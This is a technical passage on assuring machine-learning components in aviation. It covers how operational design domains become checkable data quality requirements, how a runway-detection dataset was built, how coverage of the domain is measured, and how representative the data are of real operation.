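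A reviewer could reasonably accept that the search for conditions has gone far enough when another round, by people who did not write the ODD, finds no new safety-relevant ones. That round should include hazard analysis, tests on the trained model and a comparison with independent records, because a second expert review would probably miss the same conditions as the first. The applicant should also have investigated every serious test failure and either traced it to a listed condition or passed it to the safety assessment as unexplained. More critical functions would justify more rounds and greater independence between the groups.

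The applicant also needs a plan for the remaining omissions. Kaakai and colleagues want developers to limit the model's output, back those limits with a fallback function, analyse outliers found in service, and correct the ODD where necessary. Before certification, a reviewer can check that the system will record the data needed for this analysis and that the applicant has named someone with the authority to restrict the component's use when a new condition appears.

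## How do operating conditions become data requirements that can be checked?

An ODD entry such as "distance to the runway, 280 to 6,000 metres" does not specify how many images to collect at each distance, how sharp they must be, or how precisely to mark the runway in them. DQRs specify these details, but a team can check a DQR only if it includes a quantity, a limit and a way of measuring. "Labels shall be accurate" includes none of these. A checkable version would be "In a random sample of 500 images, 99 per cent of labelled corners shall lie within two pixels of the surveyed position."

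### The attributes in objective DA-04

Under objective DA-04, EASA expects the applicant to write DQRs for all the data used in training, testing and verification. Christensen and colleagues list its number in Proposed Issue 03 as SU-DA-04. EASA's starting point is ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, to which it adds what machine learning needs, such as labels. The requirements in the right-hand column are illustrations:

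| Attribute | What it controls | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the data suit the intended use | Images come from a camera at the height and angle of the aircraft's own |
| Origin | Where each item came from | Every image carries the flight or simulator, the camera and the date |
| Traceability | The steps between origin and final use | An engineer can repeat every crop and resize from the log |
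| Annotation | How people or tools attach the answers | A written rule decides which of two visible runways to label |
| Accuracy | How close a value is to the truth | Runway corners lie within half a metre of a survey |
| Resolution | The finest detail the data can hold | Aircraft positions are no more than six seconds apart |
| Integrity | Corruption in storage, processing or transmission | A checksum (a number that changes if the file does) matches before each training run |
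| Timeliness | Whether the data apply to the period of use | Images show the runway's present markings |
| Completeness | Coverage of the ODD | Each combination of distance and sun angle has at least 50 images |
| Representativeness | Agreement with the distribution in operation | Accents in a speech data set follow their share of radio traffic |
| Independence | Separation of the three data sets | No airport appears in both training and test data |

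The right limit depends on the function. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of UK en route airspace, a computer model that replays and predicts real traffic. The twin receives radar data every six seconds. In that time an airliner at 450 knots covers about 1.4 kilometres, and one climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gains 200 feet. A six-second interval may be short enough for predicting a climb over ten minutes but too long for a last-minute collision warning.

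Requirements also have to cover what a team does to the data. In radar data, for example, some positions go missing. EASA mentions deleting the record or filling the gap, generally with the data set's mean value. For a climbing aircraft, filling a gap with the mean altitude of all recorded traffic could put a jump of thousands of feet into a smooth track. A DQR could instead require interpolation between the neighbouring positions and limit the length of gap that a team may fill.

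Origin is harder to establish when someone else supplies the data. The digital twin's wind data, for example, come already processed from a European forecasting centre. EASA lets an applicant treat a later stage in the pipeline as the origin if the applicant explains how the supplier managed the data up to that point. The applicant then relies on that explanation to account for any earlier errors. It can do more within its own part of the pipeline, and a white paper from the JARVIS project (2026), which built digital assistants for cockpits and air traffic control, emphasises version control of data sets.

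### The York method

The University of York's assurance method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), requires developers to consider the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, and to state their assumptions about the operating environment. Its example of a relevance requirement is that sensor positions in the data must match those on the vehicle, which keeps aerial views of a road out of a car's training set.

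EASA is less consistent about relevance. The objective lists it separately from completeness and representativeness, but the suggested means of compliance defines it as those two properties. York's approach of keeping relevance separate is more useful. For example, overhead satellite photographs of every runway in the ODD could cover all the airports and still be irrelevant to a camera in an aircraft's nose.

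York's *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) treats accuracy more broadly than EASA's list does. Its accuracy category includes sensor errors, labelling errors, faulty collection software and configuration management, so it covers some of what EASA calls integrity and traceability.

Balance has no direct counterpart in DA-04. It concerns proportions within the data set, such as the number of examples in each class, regardless of how often they occur in operation. Balance can conflict with representativeness. For example, if one approach in 100 takes place in haze, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about 100 hazy ones, which may be too few to learn from. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends including enough examples of every operational situation, but evaluating performance on data with the proportions expected in operation. A team could therefore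 add hazy images to the training set while keeping them at about 1% of the test set.

EASA wants applicants to consider representativeness in all three data sets, so an applicant who adjusts the proportions in the training data should record them as a separate data quality requirement (DQR) and explain why. The ACAS Xu networks performed worst where a turn was necessary, so for them this requirement could have specified more examples of turns.

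### From the approach cone to the image

Runway detection offers a worked example with public data. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released *LARD*, a data set of mostly synthetic images with some hand-labelled frames from real landings. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, by a team from Airbus, the French railway company SNCF and several research bodies, then applies the data steps of the draft industry standard to LARD.

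The team began with a system-level condition called the approach cone, the set of positions and attitudes from which the system must support a landing. The table gives its limits, together with those that Bougacha and colleagues later adopted for LARD 2.0:

| Parameter | Original cone | LARD 2.0 cone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the start of the runway |
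| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24°, falling to ±18.5° within 2,500 m |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30°, falling to ±15° within 4,500 m and ±10° within 2,500 m |

The original limit of 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point conflicts with the ODD's requirement that the whole runway be visible. The aiming point is a marking 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so at that distance the aircraft has already flown about 150 metres past the start, and the near corners are behind the camera. The team may have measured from the start of the runway, as LARD 2.0 does, but a new data team would follow the written definition. Drawing what the camera would see at a limit is an easy way to validate it.

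The next step is to project the cone onto the image, which converts distance into a property of the image, the runway's size in pixels. For a camera with focal length F, measured in pixels, an object of width W at distance d appears about F × W ÷ d pixels wide. An example file for LARD 2.0 specifies an image 1,024 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, so F is 512 ÷ tan 30°, or about 887. A runway 45 metres wide then appears about 143 pixels wide at 280 metres and 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres. If the runway is three kilometres long and the aircraft is on a three-degree approach, the runway appears about 16 pixels tall at 6,000 metres.

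The team wrote four data quality requirements, covering source suitability, completeness, representativeness and accuracy, but gave none of them a numerical limit. The closest they came was in their checks, where they considered a bounding box of 25 by 25 pixels large enough for a person to detect a runway. An applicant could turn this into a requirement such as "99 per cent of labelled boxes shall have an area of at least 625 pixels". A program could check this by multiplying the width and height of every box and counting those smaller than 625 pixels.

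When the team plotted the box areas, the vast majority were above 625 pixels. Few boxes were very large, and the team warned that this shortage might bias learning when the aircraft is close to the runway.

The other checks produced mixed results:

| Requirement | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Compared the ODD with what Google Earth Studio can render | No bad weather or realistic night scenes, and no comparison yet with real camera images |
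| Completeness | Plotted aircraft positions and airports | Training positions throughout the cone, and airports around the world |
| Representativeness | Compared image features in the training, test and real images | Similar distributions, but with runways slightly lower and further right in real images |
| Accuracy | Calculated the corner labels by projection | Requirement accepted as met |

After the first result, the team restricted the ODD to clear daylight. The image generator's limits therefore narrowed the conditions in which the landing system could operate. An applicant would have to validate this restriction as a derived requirement. The team later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render weather and different lighting, so the restriction was no longer necessary.

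To check representativeness, the team compared the training set with the test set, which it assumed faithfully represented the ODD. Most of both sets came from the same generator, so their agreement shows that the generator is consistent, but not that real approaches follow the same distribution. The team could not check this with the real images, because they had no recorded distance and the time left before landing had to be used as a substitute.

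The accuracy requirement depended on the runway corner coordinates, which also needed checking because projection places a corner where its coordinates put it, even if they are wrong. When Bougacha and colleagues prepared LARD 2.0, they started from an open worldwide database of runway corners and found errors that were usually a few metres but could be larger where airports had repainted the markings.

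### What LARD 2.0 changed

To correct the coordinates, Bougacha and colleagues rendered each runway end from directly above and discarded unusable views. They labelled the threshold stripes by hand in 500 images, trained a detector on them, and used it to find the corners in the rest. They then converted the corners' pixel positions back into coordinates. The labels for one learned model therefore depend on a second, so the second model needs an accuracy requirement too.

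LARD 2.0 covers 260 busy airports, including those with several runways. The original ODD allowed the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of only one runway, although airports with two or more runways handle about 80 per cent of commercial traffic. LARD 2.0 labels each runway in an image separately, according to whether the aircraft is inside that runway's cone. An "extended" category covers cases where a parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit.

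For each runway and each of five image sources, the team drew ten random positions from each of three distance segments. With about 980 runways, this should have produced about 147,000 images, but only about 110,000 passed quality control. Some positions lay inside hillsides, and some runways had missing markings or impossible slopes. If most of the hillside cases came from mountain airports, the cleaned set would contain fewer images of those airports than planned. A DQR on terrain should therefore apply to the images that remain after cleaning.

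The sampling also produces few images from the end of the approach. The closest segment runs from 2,500 metres to 280 and receives a third of the images. Uniform sampling within it puts only about one in 24 of all images between 560 and 280 metres, even though the runway's apparent width doubles over that distance. Aircraft positions on real approaches are also unlikely to be uniformly distributed, since pilots try to stay near the centreline. Uniform sampling therefore suits a completeness requirement better than a representativeness one.

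Bougacha and colleagues' benchmark scores show why a requirement should state how precisely a box must fit. Their detector trained only on runways inside the cone scored 0.97 when a box had to overlap the true one by 50 per cent, and 0.81 at 75 per cent. It nearly always found the runway but often placed the box loosely. Its average score over a range of overlaps was 0.70.

They also introduced a score meant to be fairer near the edge of the cone. It counts whichever selection of extended runways gives the detector its best result. Since the selection can be empty, this score should never be lower than the ordinary one. However, the strict detector's reported score fell from 0.697 to 0.688, so the calculation probably does not find the best selection. The detector trained on both categories scored 0.698 on the new score, but its lead of about 0.01 is roughly the size of the unexplained drop,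 so the new score cannot show which detector is better.

### Validating the requirements themselves

The checks on LARD verify a data set. Under DA-07, the applicant must also validate the DQRs. This usually starts with tracing each one to an ODD parameter or a hazard, because a limit without such a trace may be arbitrary.

The 625-pixel limit comes from a judgement about human eyesight, and a network may need more pixels or fewer. The limit would also conflict with the ODD of LARD 2.0. With the camera and runway used above, the runway seen from the centreline reaches 625 pixels only within about two kilometres, while the ODD extends to six. The applicant would have to use a sharper camera, shorten the range, or show that the detector works when the runway appears smaller in the image.

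The required accuracy of the corner labels depends on a hazard, an error in the aircraft's calculated position. If the safety assessment allows a sideways error of 2 metres at 280 metres from the runway and 20 metres at 6,000 metres, these limits correspond to about six and three pixels with the same camera. A single limit of five pixels would be acceptable close to the runway but too loose far away. Label error can take up only part of each limit, because the network and the camera also add errors.

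*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example from the car industry, a requirement for 10,000 fully annotated images. A checking tool rejects a set of 11,000 images because only 9,500 have annotations. Reviewers must separately confirm that the requirement is unambiguous, that it traces to the system's requirements, and that 10,000 images are enough for the ODD. The last check matters most because, at ten frames per second, 17 minutes of video from one street would supply 10,000 images, which would pass the tool's check once annotated.

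*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes how an applicant can provide evidence that data are representative. The applicant writes the representativeness requirement under DA-04, defines a target distribution for each parameter, measures how well the data fit it, and presents the result for the final data verification under DM-08. The method takes the ODD as given. A data set could perfectly match a wrong target distribution and pass every later step, so the source of that distribution needs its own review.

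Even with sound limits, a data set can meet every DQR and still produce an unsafe model. The runway ODD requires a fully visible runway in every image. A team that followed it exactly would collect no images without a runway, so the detector would not be trained to return no detection when a runway is absent. If a crew switched on the system while lined up with a motorway, the detector might identify the road as a runway. Images without a runway lie outside the ODD, so no ODD parameter leads to a requirement for them. Tracing DQRs to the ODD alone is therefore insufficient, because this requirement comes from the hazard of a false detection.

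### Making the data worse on purpose

Experts can rarely say from experience whether three pixels of label error will matter to a network. A degradation trial can supply the missing reason for a limit. The team damages good data by known amounts and finds the point at which the component stops meeting its requirements. For corner labels, it could work like this:

1. Select images whose labels several people have checked, and set some aside for testing.
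2. Copy the training labels and move the corners by one, two, four and eight pixels.
3. Train several models on each copy, because random starting weights also affect the result.
4. Test every model against the undamaged labels, using the error that matters to the landing system.
5. Set the DQR below the smallest shift that causes a failure, with a margin.

The kind of error matters as much as the amount. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) lists four kinds: wrong classes, misplaced boxes, missing boxes and boxes around nothing. A runway detector has only one class, so the first does not apply, but each of the other three could need its own trial and limit.

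A team should also test random and systematic label shifts separately. If labels scatter around the true position with a standard deviation of four pixels, the average of 100 independent labels will typically be wrong by about 0.4 pixels, but if every label is four pixels too far left, the average will stay four pixels off no matter how many images are added. The DQR therefore needs one limit for the scatter and a stricter one for the average offset.

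Results should also be reported by distance, because distant objects have smaller boxes, and a small position error reduces the overlap of a small box more. Shifting a seven-pixel-wide box sideways by one pixel reduces its overlap with the original to 75 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for a box 100 pixels wide.

To set a requirement for resolution, the team would lower the resolution of the training images but test at the resolution of the aircraft's camera. Halving the resolution leaves the most distant runways in LARD 2.0 about three pixels wide. If detection worsened only beyond four kilometres, the DQR could allow lower-resolution images for shorter distances and exclude them for longer ones.

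Neither LARD study reports a trial of this kind, so their image-size and label standards are still based on judgement. Dario and colleagues tested a trained detector on images with added blur and noise but did not alter its training data, so their tests do not show how flaws in that data would affect the detector.

A limit found this way applies to one model and one training method. *Smooth bounding box* proposes enlarging or shrinking label boxes by a fixed number of pixels during training to make a detector less sensitive to labelling mistakes. A team that adopted such a method would need to repeat the trial. The starting labels must also be good, since the trial measures only the effect of errors that the team adds.

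### Tracing between the data and the domain

According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, the draft industry standard calls for traceability in both directions between the ODD and the data. Tracing from the ODD to the data reveals conditions with too few examples, while tracing back reveals examples that fall outside the ODD, such as the LARD images that Dario and colleagues removed.

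Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a 2026 plan for a doctoral thesis, proposes a formal method for cars and uncrewed aircraft that draws on EASA's objectives. It describes the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each combines the vehicle's possible movements, those of other traffic, and environmental conditions such as a minimum light level. Logical constraints remove impossible combinations. The method then links every scenario s to D(s), the data points that match it, and assesses three properties:

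- Completeness: D(s) contains at least one data point for every scenario.
- Sufficient support: D(s) contains at least a chosen minimum number.
- Support distribution: the data are spread over the scenarios without bias.

If the minimum were 100 images, a scenario with 12 would pass the first test but fail the second. The team would then collect more images for that scenario and remove data that match no scenario. Rabe expects this to shrink data sets without harming performance, but the trials on three public driving data sets are still to come.

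Automatically deleting data that match no ODD entry can destroy evidence that the ODD may be incomplete. For example, if 300 images show snow on the runway and the ODD has no entry for snow, deleting them makes the trace consistent but hides the possible gap. Reviewers should see unmatched data before anyone deletes them and ask whether the aircraft could encounter those conditions.

The requirements also need a rule for borderline data. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same aircraft position could be inside the cone in one image source and outside it in another, because the runway's location differs by a few metres between the sources. They added tolerance margins so that these differences would not change the label.

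These checks are possible only if someone has recorded the relevant conditions. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses the elements of an ODD to look for gaps in existing urban driving data sets, and finds that some elements are harder to extract from the data than others. An applicant who reuses old images may have the same difficulty, so the DQRs should specify which conditions the team must record with each image.

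*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in an experimental detector that identifies vehicles from surveillance aircraft. Some images had no details of lighting or weather, which lowered the data set's score in the team's assessment. The team rotated and rescaled images to add variety, but this cannot supply missing weather or lighting. Later monitoring found vehicles and conditions that the data did not include.

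Their method combines the scores of separate activities into a weighted total. With equal weights, one activity at 40 out of 100 and three at 100 would average 85, which falls in the band they call "strong assurance". An applicant should therefore require the data to pass each essential DQR separately, so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a missing condition.

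## How is the coverage of the domain by the data measured?

To measure how completely a data set covers the ODD, a team has to divide the domain into regions and decide how much data each region needs. The result depends on those two choices as well as on the data.

### Counting the data in each cell

For objective DM-07, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes. The applicant splits each parameter's range into bins, which should be as fine as the parameter requires. Each combination of bins, one per parameter, forms a hypercube, and the applicant counts the data points in each hypercube. EASA gives no minimum count, so the applicant has to set one and justify it.

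Suppose the runway detector's ODD has six parameters with five bins each, which makes 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. With 50,000 images there are 3.2 per cell on average, which might seem enough to fill them all. But if the images fall uniformly at random, some cells will receive eight or nine and others none. For K cells and N images, the expected number of empty cells is about:

K × e^(−N/K) = 15,625 × e^(−3.2) ≈ 640

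That is 4 per cent of the cells. If the applicant requires at least five images per cell, about 78 per cent of the cells have too few.

Random collection closes such gaps slowly. The team would need about 151,000 images in total to reduce the expected number of empty cells to one, and more if the images came from real flights, which do not spread evenly over the domain. If the team can choose its conditions, for example in a simulator, it can fill the 640 empty cells with 640 more images, so a list of the empty cells is more useful than a coverage percentage.

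The number of cells also grows quickly. Using ten bins per parameter instead of five raises it from 15,625 to a million, and adding two more parameters raises it to 100 million. A camera recording ten images per second would then need 116 days to put one image in each cell, even if no two images fell in the same cell.

### Covering pairs of parameters

Software testers have long faced the same problem with programs that have many settings. Their usual answer, combinatorial testing, is to cover every combination of a few settings at a time. For eight parameters with ten bins each, the numbers are:

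| Combinations to cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Each parameter separately | 80 |
| Every pair of parameters | 2,800 |
| Every group of three | 56,000 |
| All eight together | 100,000,000 |

Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations of bins, making 2,800 combinations in total. Each image covers one combination in each of the 28 pairs. A thousand images drawn uniformly at random would therefore probably cover all 2,800, but would fill at most 0.001 per cent of the 100 million cells.

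In two later objectives, LM-16 for the trained model and IMP-12 for the ML constituent, EASA expects the applicant to evaluate performance with "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". It does not specify how finely to divide each parameter, or whether every pair of bins needs data. Under DM-08, the test data must also cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level" of completeness, which EASA does not define. An applicant would be wise to settle both points with the agency before collecting data.

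Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions together. These four images cover every pair of values for three conditions:

| Sun | Sky | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| High | Overcast | Dry |
| High | Clear | Wet |
| Low | Overcast | Wet |
| Low | Clear | Dry |

None of them shows a wet runway under a low sun in a clear sky, when glare from the water is likely to be worst. Pairwise coverage would have included the conditions in which TaxiNet had trouble with shadows, because the trouble occurred whenever a clear sky coincided with certain times of day, provided that both parameters were on the list.

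Covering groups of three would include the glare but could miss a failure that occurs only when four conditions combine. A team can instead use its hazard analysis to identify parameters that are likely to act together, and cover every combination of them. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* describes CACTus, a framework that similarly uses combinatorial testing and expert judgement to reduce an ODD to a manageable set of scenarios.

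Some measures do not divide the domain into cells, but they have other weaknesses. One is the share of the domain inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. In a box-shaped domain with eight parameters, 256 data points, one at each corner, would give a hull that fills the whole domain even if the interior contained no data. Another measure is the sum of the volumes of spheres drawn around each data point, as a share of the domain. Stefani and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100 per cent. They report that kernel density estimation is more promising. This method smooths the data into a continuous density and identifies the regions where it is low.

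### A method for covering every combination

Stefani and colleagues keep the requirement to cover every combination but try to reduce the number of combinations first. Their method has five steps:

1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Identify dependencies between the remaining parameters, from physics where possible and otherwise from data.
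3. Use these dependencies to write constraints that remove impossible or harmless combinations.
4. Divide what remains into bins, with finer bins where a parameter matters more to safety.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one data point, list the empty ones, run new scenarios to fill them, and repeat until none are empty.

They tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has only five parameters, so they skipped the grouping step:

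| Parameter | Range | Original bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

The original bins produce 55,296,000 cells. Giving two of the parameters a single bin each reduces this to 192,000. The constraints remove encounters that cannot end in a near miss and those in which the vertical gap is growing, leaving 76,416 cells.

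Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The rows filled 2,001 of the 76,416 cells (2.62 per cent). Before the constraints, the same rows had filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36 per cent), so the constraints removed more than two-thirds of the filled cells. The avoidance manoeuvres may explain this, because the gap starts to grow once an aircraft moves out of the way.

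Coverage is low because the simulated flights resembled one another, not because there were too few data. If the 1.97 million rows had fallen uniformly at random over the 192,000 cells, only about seven cells would have been empty. But the aircraft generally began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before the closest point, for instance, so few rows would combine a fast climb with 50 seconds left. The researchers had not designed the simulations to cover the ODD, and the result is useful mainly as a list of what to simulate next.

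Looking at each parameter separately would have given a much better impression. *Coverage-Driven Verification* did this for simulations from the same research programme, also with 1.97 million rows:

| Parameter | Share of the range between the lowest and highest values | Share of bins with data |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 93% | 90% |
| Own vertical speed | 88% | 64% |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 375% | 100% |

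The first measure is weaker, because two extreme values alone would score 100 per cent. It can also exceed 100 per cent when the data extend beyond the ODD, as they do for time. The second measure is better, but the data would have filled about 58 per cent of the cells if the filled bins had combined freely, whereas the joint count by Stefani and colleagues was about 3 per cent. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different ranges and bins. The exact bin figures are also puzzling, because *Coverage-Driven Verification* gives 89.65 per cent for relative altitude, which is impossible with the 100 bins it lists.

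### Which parameters can a team leave out?

In the VerticalCAS study, a judgement about which parameters mattered reduced the number of cells from 55 million to 192,000, a cut of 99.7 per cent. Constraints based on the physics of flight then removed 60 per cent of the remaining cells. Because the judgement removed far more cells, it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the constraints.

Stefani and colleagues gave the previous advice a single bin because it serves to stop the system from switching back and forth and does not describe where the aircraft are. But it is an input to the system and can change the right advice. Suppose the system told the pilot to climb a second ago, and the aircraft's positions now slightly favour a descent. Continuing the climb may be safer, whereas a pilot who had received no advice should descend. With one bin, data from either case would count as covering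 both. If the developers had trained a separate network for each of the nine values, eight of the networks could go untested while the coverage report showed 100 per cent. *Coverage-Driven Verification* also leaves out the previous advice, but gives simplification as the reason.

The other aircraft's vertical speed received a single bin because it never varied in the simulations. A coverage measure should report this gap. Stefani and colleagues argue that the own aircraft's vertical speed captures the relative motion, but that holds only while the other aircraft flies level. Two encounters with the same closing speed may also require different advice, because an aircraft that is already descending needs time to stop its descent before it can climb.

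Restoring the two parameters would reduce the unconstrained coverage from 3.36 per cent to at most about 0.1 per cent. As long as the other aircraft always flew level, new simulations could fill no more than one in 32 cells of the original grid, even if they filled all 192,000 cells.

An applicant can test such a judgement before relying on it. For grouped parameters, Stefani and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis or a temporary return to finer ranges, and a sensitivity analysis would also suit a parameter that the applicant wants to drop. The applicant could pick 300 cells at random, vary only that parameter in each, and see whether the system's advice changes. If the advice doesn't change in any of them, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident that the parameter affects the advice in no more than about 1 per cent of cells. The advice would also stay the same if the network wrongly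 ignored the parameter, so the applicant should also check whether the correct advice changes, for example in the tables that the network is meant to reproduce.

Another option is to cover every combination of bins for the three remaining parameters and every pair of bins from any two of the five. There are 19,280 such pairs, about a quarter of the 76,416 cells, so the extra requirement would be fairly small. It would also have revealed the level flights, because the other aircraft's vertical speed stayed in one of its 32 bins, which left at least 6,231 pairs without data.

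The bin sizes are also a matter of judgement. Stefani and colleagues divided each range into equal bins, although they point out that some warning times matter more than others. Wider bins can raise the coverage percentage without any new data. For example, doubling the width of every bin would cut the number of cells from 192,000 to 24,000, and the percentage would either stay the same or rise.

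*Coverage-Driven Verification* prohibits changing the number of bins to reach full coverage. Yet it uses 20 bins instead of the usual 100 for the other aircraft's speed in a related system, partly because 100 would have left some bins with too little data. With 20 bins, coverage for that parameter was 100 per cent. There may be a good engineering reason for wide bins, such as a speed range too narrow to affect the advice, but the applicant should record it before counting the data.

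### What the MLEAP project found

Dividing the domain into cells suits a component with a few numerical inputs. The MLEAP Consortium looked for methods that could also work on images and speech. According to slides from a July 2024 event (EASA, 2024), it identified more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20 for testing. The consortium first tried them on small public data sets, then applied the most promising to aviation examples, including the ACAS Xu tables and a system that inspects photographs of aircraft for dents and lightning damage.

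One method was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Plotting the data along the first two or three of these directions lets people inspect them visually. According to EASA's guidance, a complete data set should fill the plot evenly, and clusters and empty areas are possible signs of missing data.

ACAS Xu was a good test of this expectation because its tables are complete by design. The plot still showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance, so an uneven plot does not prove that data are missing. An even plot does not prove completeness either, because a two-dimensional plot of the 100 million cells above would show only two of the eight parameters. Each combination of their bins would represent a million cells, and data in one cell could hide missing data in the others.

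Graph-based analysis searches for gaps more directly. It starts with broad conditions such as "fog", adds others to form combinations such as "fog at dusk", and reports the broadest conditions or combinations that have too few examples. If a data set has no fog, the team sees one gap instead of hundreds of separate combinations. The analysis works best with a small number of named categories. The method of Stefani and colleagues can handle such categories only if they have a natural order. The results of graph-based analysis depend on the minimum number of examples required. For example, 12 images of fog at dusk count as a gap if the minimum is 30 but not if it is 10. The consortium tested graph-based analysis mostly on small public data sets, so there is little evidence of how well it works on aviation data.

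Other methods gave less direct information about completeness:

| Method | How it works | What the consortium found |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Records how strongly the parts of a trained network respond to the data | Flexible, but needs access to the inside of the network |
| Feature-space measures | Examine how a trained model separates and groups examples | Some clear results for handwritten digits, but no usable boundary between classes for aircraft damage |
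| Similarity between samples | Compares numerical representations of recordings or images | None of four speech representations captured meaning |
| Completeness ratios | Count missing values and examples of each combination | Suitable for tables and image records, but not tried on aviation data |

Two of the methods gave conflicting results on the same data. A second version of the inspection data set was enlarged by augmentation, which usually means adding altered copies of existing images. The points on the PCA plot became denser, which the consortium read as greater completeness. A team using only PCA might have thought that augmentation had filled a gap in the data. But neuron coverage showed the same trends with and without augmentation, and the consortium concluded that the model was not learning from the added images.

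A simple count showed the largest gap in the inspection data. There were 5,225 photographs of dents but only 37 of lightning damage, and just three of those 37 were in the test set. A detector that missed half of all lightning damage would still have a one in eight chance of finding it in all three. Three images are therefore too few to show whether a detector meets the project's target of over 95 per cent accuracy. Teams should start with counts like these before trying more elaborate methods.

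In its final report, the MLEAP Consortium calls the information from all the tested methods "fuzzy" and says it needs rigorous expert analysis. Most of the methods were not designed to measure completeness, and none could separate the many factors that affect it. The consortium recommends using the trained model's behaviour, as well as the ODD, to find weaknesses in the data set. In guidance that draws on this work, EASA calls for a case-by-case assessment with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

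This is a reasonable reading of the results, but it gives applicants no pass mark, and two experts could disagree about the same plot. For representativeness, EASA advises setting the requirements for a technique before using it, so that nobody justifies a result afterwards. A team could take the same precaution here by writing down in advance which results would make it collect more data. It could also ask a second expert to interpret the plots independently.

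### What a full grid can hide

Coverage figures apply only to the parameters on the list. Suppose a team fills each of the runway detector's 15,625 cells with ten images, all taken through a clean camera window, so that coverage is 100 per cent. If someone then adds the state of the window as a seventh parameter, with one bin for clean glass and one for raindrops, the number of cells doubles and coverage falls to 50 per cent, although the images are the same. The first figure could not show that a parameter was missing, so the search for missing parameters has to use other methods.

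A higher minimum count offers some protection if the data come from varied real flights. Suppose raindrops cover the window on 5 per cent of flights, whatever the other conditions. The chance that a cell includes at least one such flight is 40 per cent if its images come from ten separate flights and 95 per cent if they come from 60. Simulated images offer no such protection unless the simulator renders raindrops on the window.

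The images in a cell may also be too similar. If a team divides the LARD 2.0 distance range into five bins, each bin is 1,144 metres long. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second crosses a bin in about 16 seconds, and a camera recording ten images per second takes about 160 images in that time. These could all fall in the same cell and meet a minimum of 100 images per cell, yet they would show a single runway in the same weather and light. A better requirement would set a minimum number of separate approaches and airports for each cell.

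Software can find some of this repetition. In the inspection data, the open-source tool Cleanlab flagged 143 of the 3,659 training photographs of dents as near-duplicates. But the first and last images of a 16-second approach could look different enough for such a check to miss them, even though they share the same background.

The data also needs to vary within small cells. A VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time. If the correct advice changes from "climb" to "descend" within a cell, a single data point tests only one side of the change. A team could test several points in each cell and split any cell where the system's advice or the correct advice varies.

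Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still behave wrongly in a filled cell, because a filled cell shows only that a test took place there. They suggest deliberately adding faults to the system to see whether the tests in each region detect them. If the tests in a cell missed most of these faults, the team would need better tests there, even if the cell already held far more points than the minimum.

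## How is it shown that the data match real operation?

A data set can fill every cell of the ODD and still give a misleading failure rate, because cell counts ignore how often each condition occurs in operation. Suppose a runway detector fails on 2 per cent of clear images and 20 per cent of hazy ones. A team tests it on 1,000 images, 50 of them hazy, and measures this failure rate:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

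In service, 30 per cent of the approaches on which crews use the detector turn out to be hazy. The failure rate is then:

0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%

The test set covers both conditions, so it is complete. However, it is not representative, because haze is six times as common in operation as in the test set.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, shows the same effect. It describes a neural network that uses simulated images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. The network's mean squared error, combined over both outputs, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in morning, afternoon and overcast conditions but 15.7 at night. The average was 6.4 because about a quarter of the test images came from each condition. It would be about 3.9 for an operator that made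 5 per cent of its landings at night, and about 9.5 for one that made half of them at night. The network performed worst at night even though night images also made up a quarter of the training data.

### Oversampling rare conditions

A representative test set contains few examples of rare conditions, which are often the dangerous ones. In the haze example, the team would estimate the failure rate in haze from 50 images, with about ten failures and a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Adding hazy images makes this estimate more precise but distorts the overall failure rate. With equal numbers of clear and hazy images, the detector would appear to fail 11 per cent of the time.

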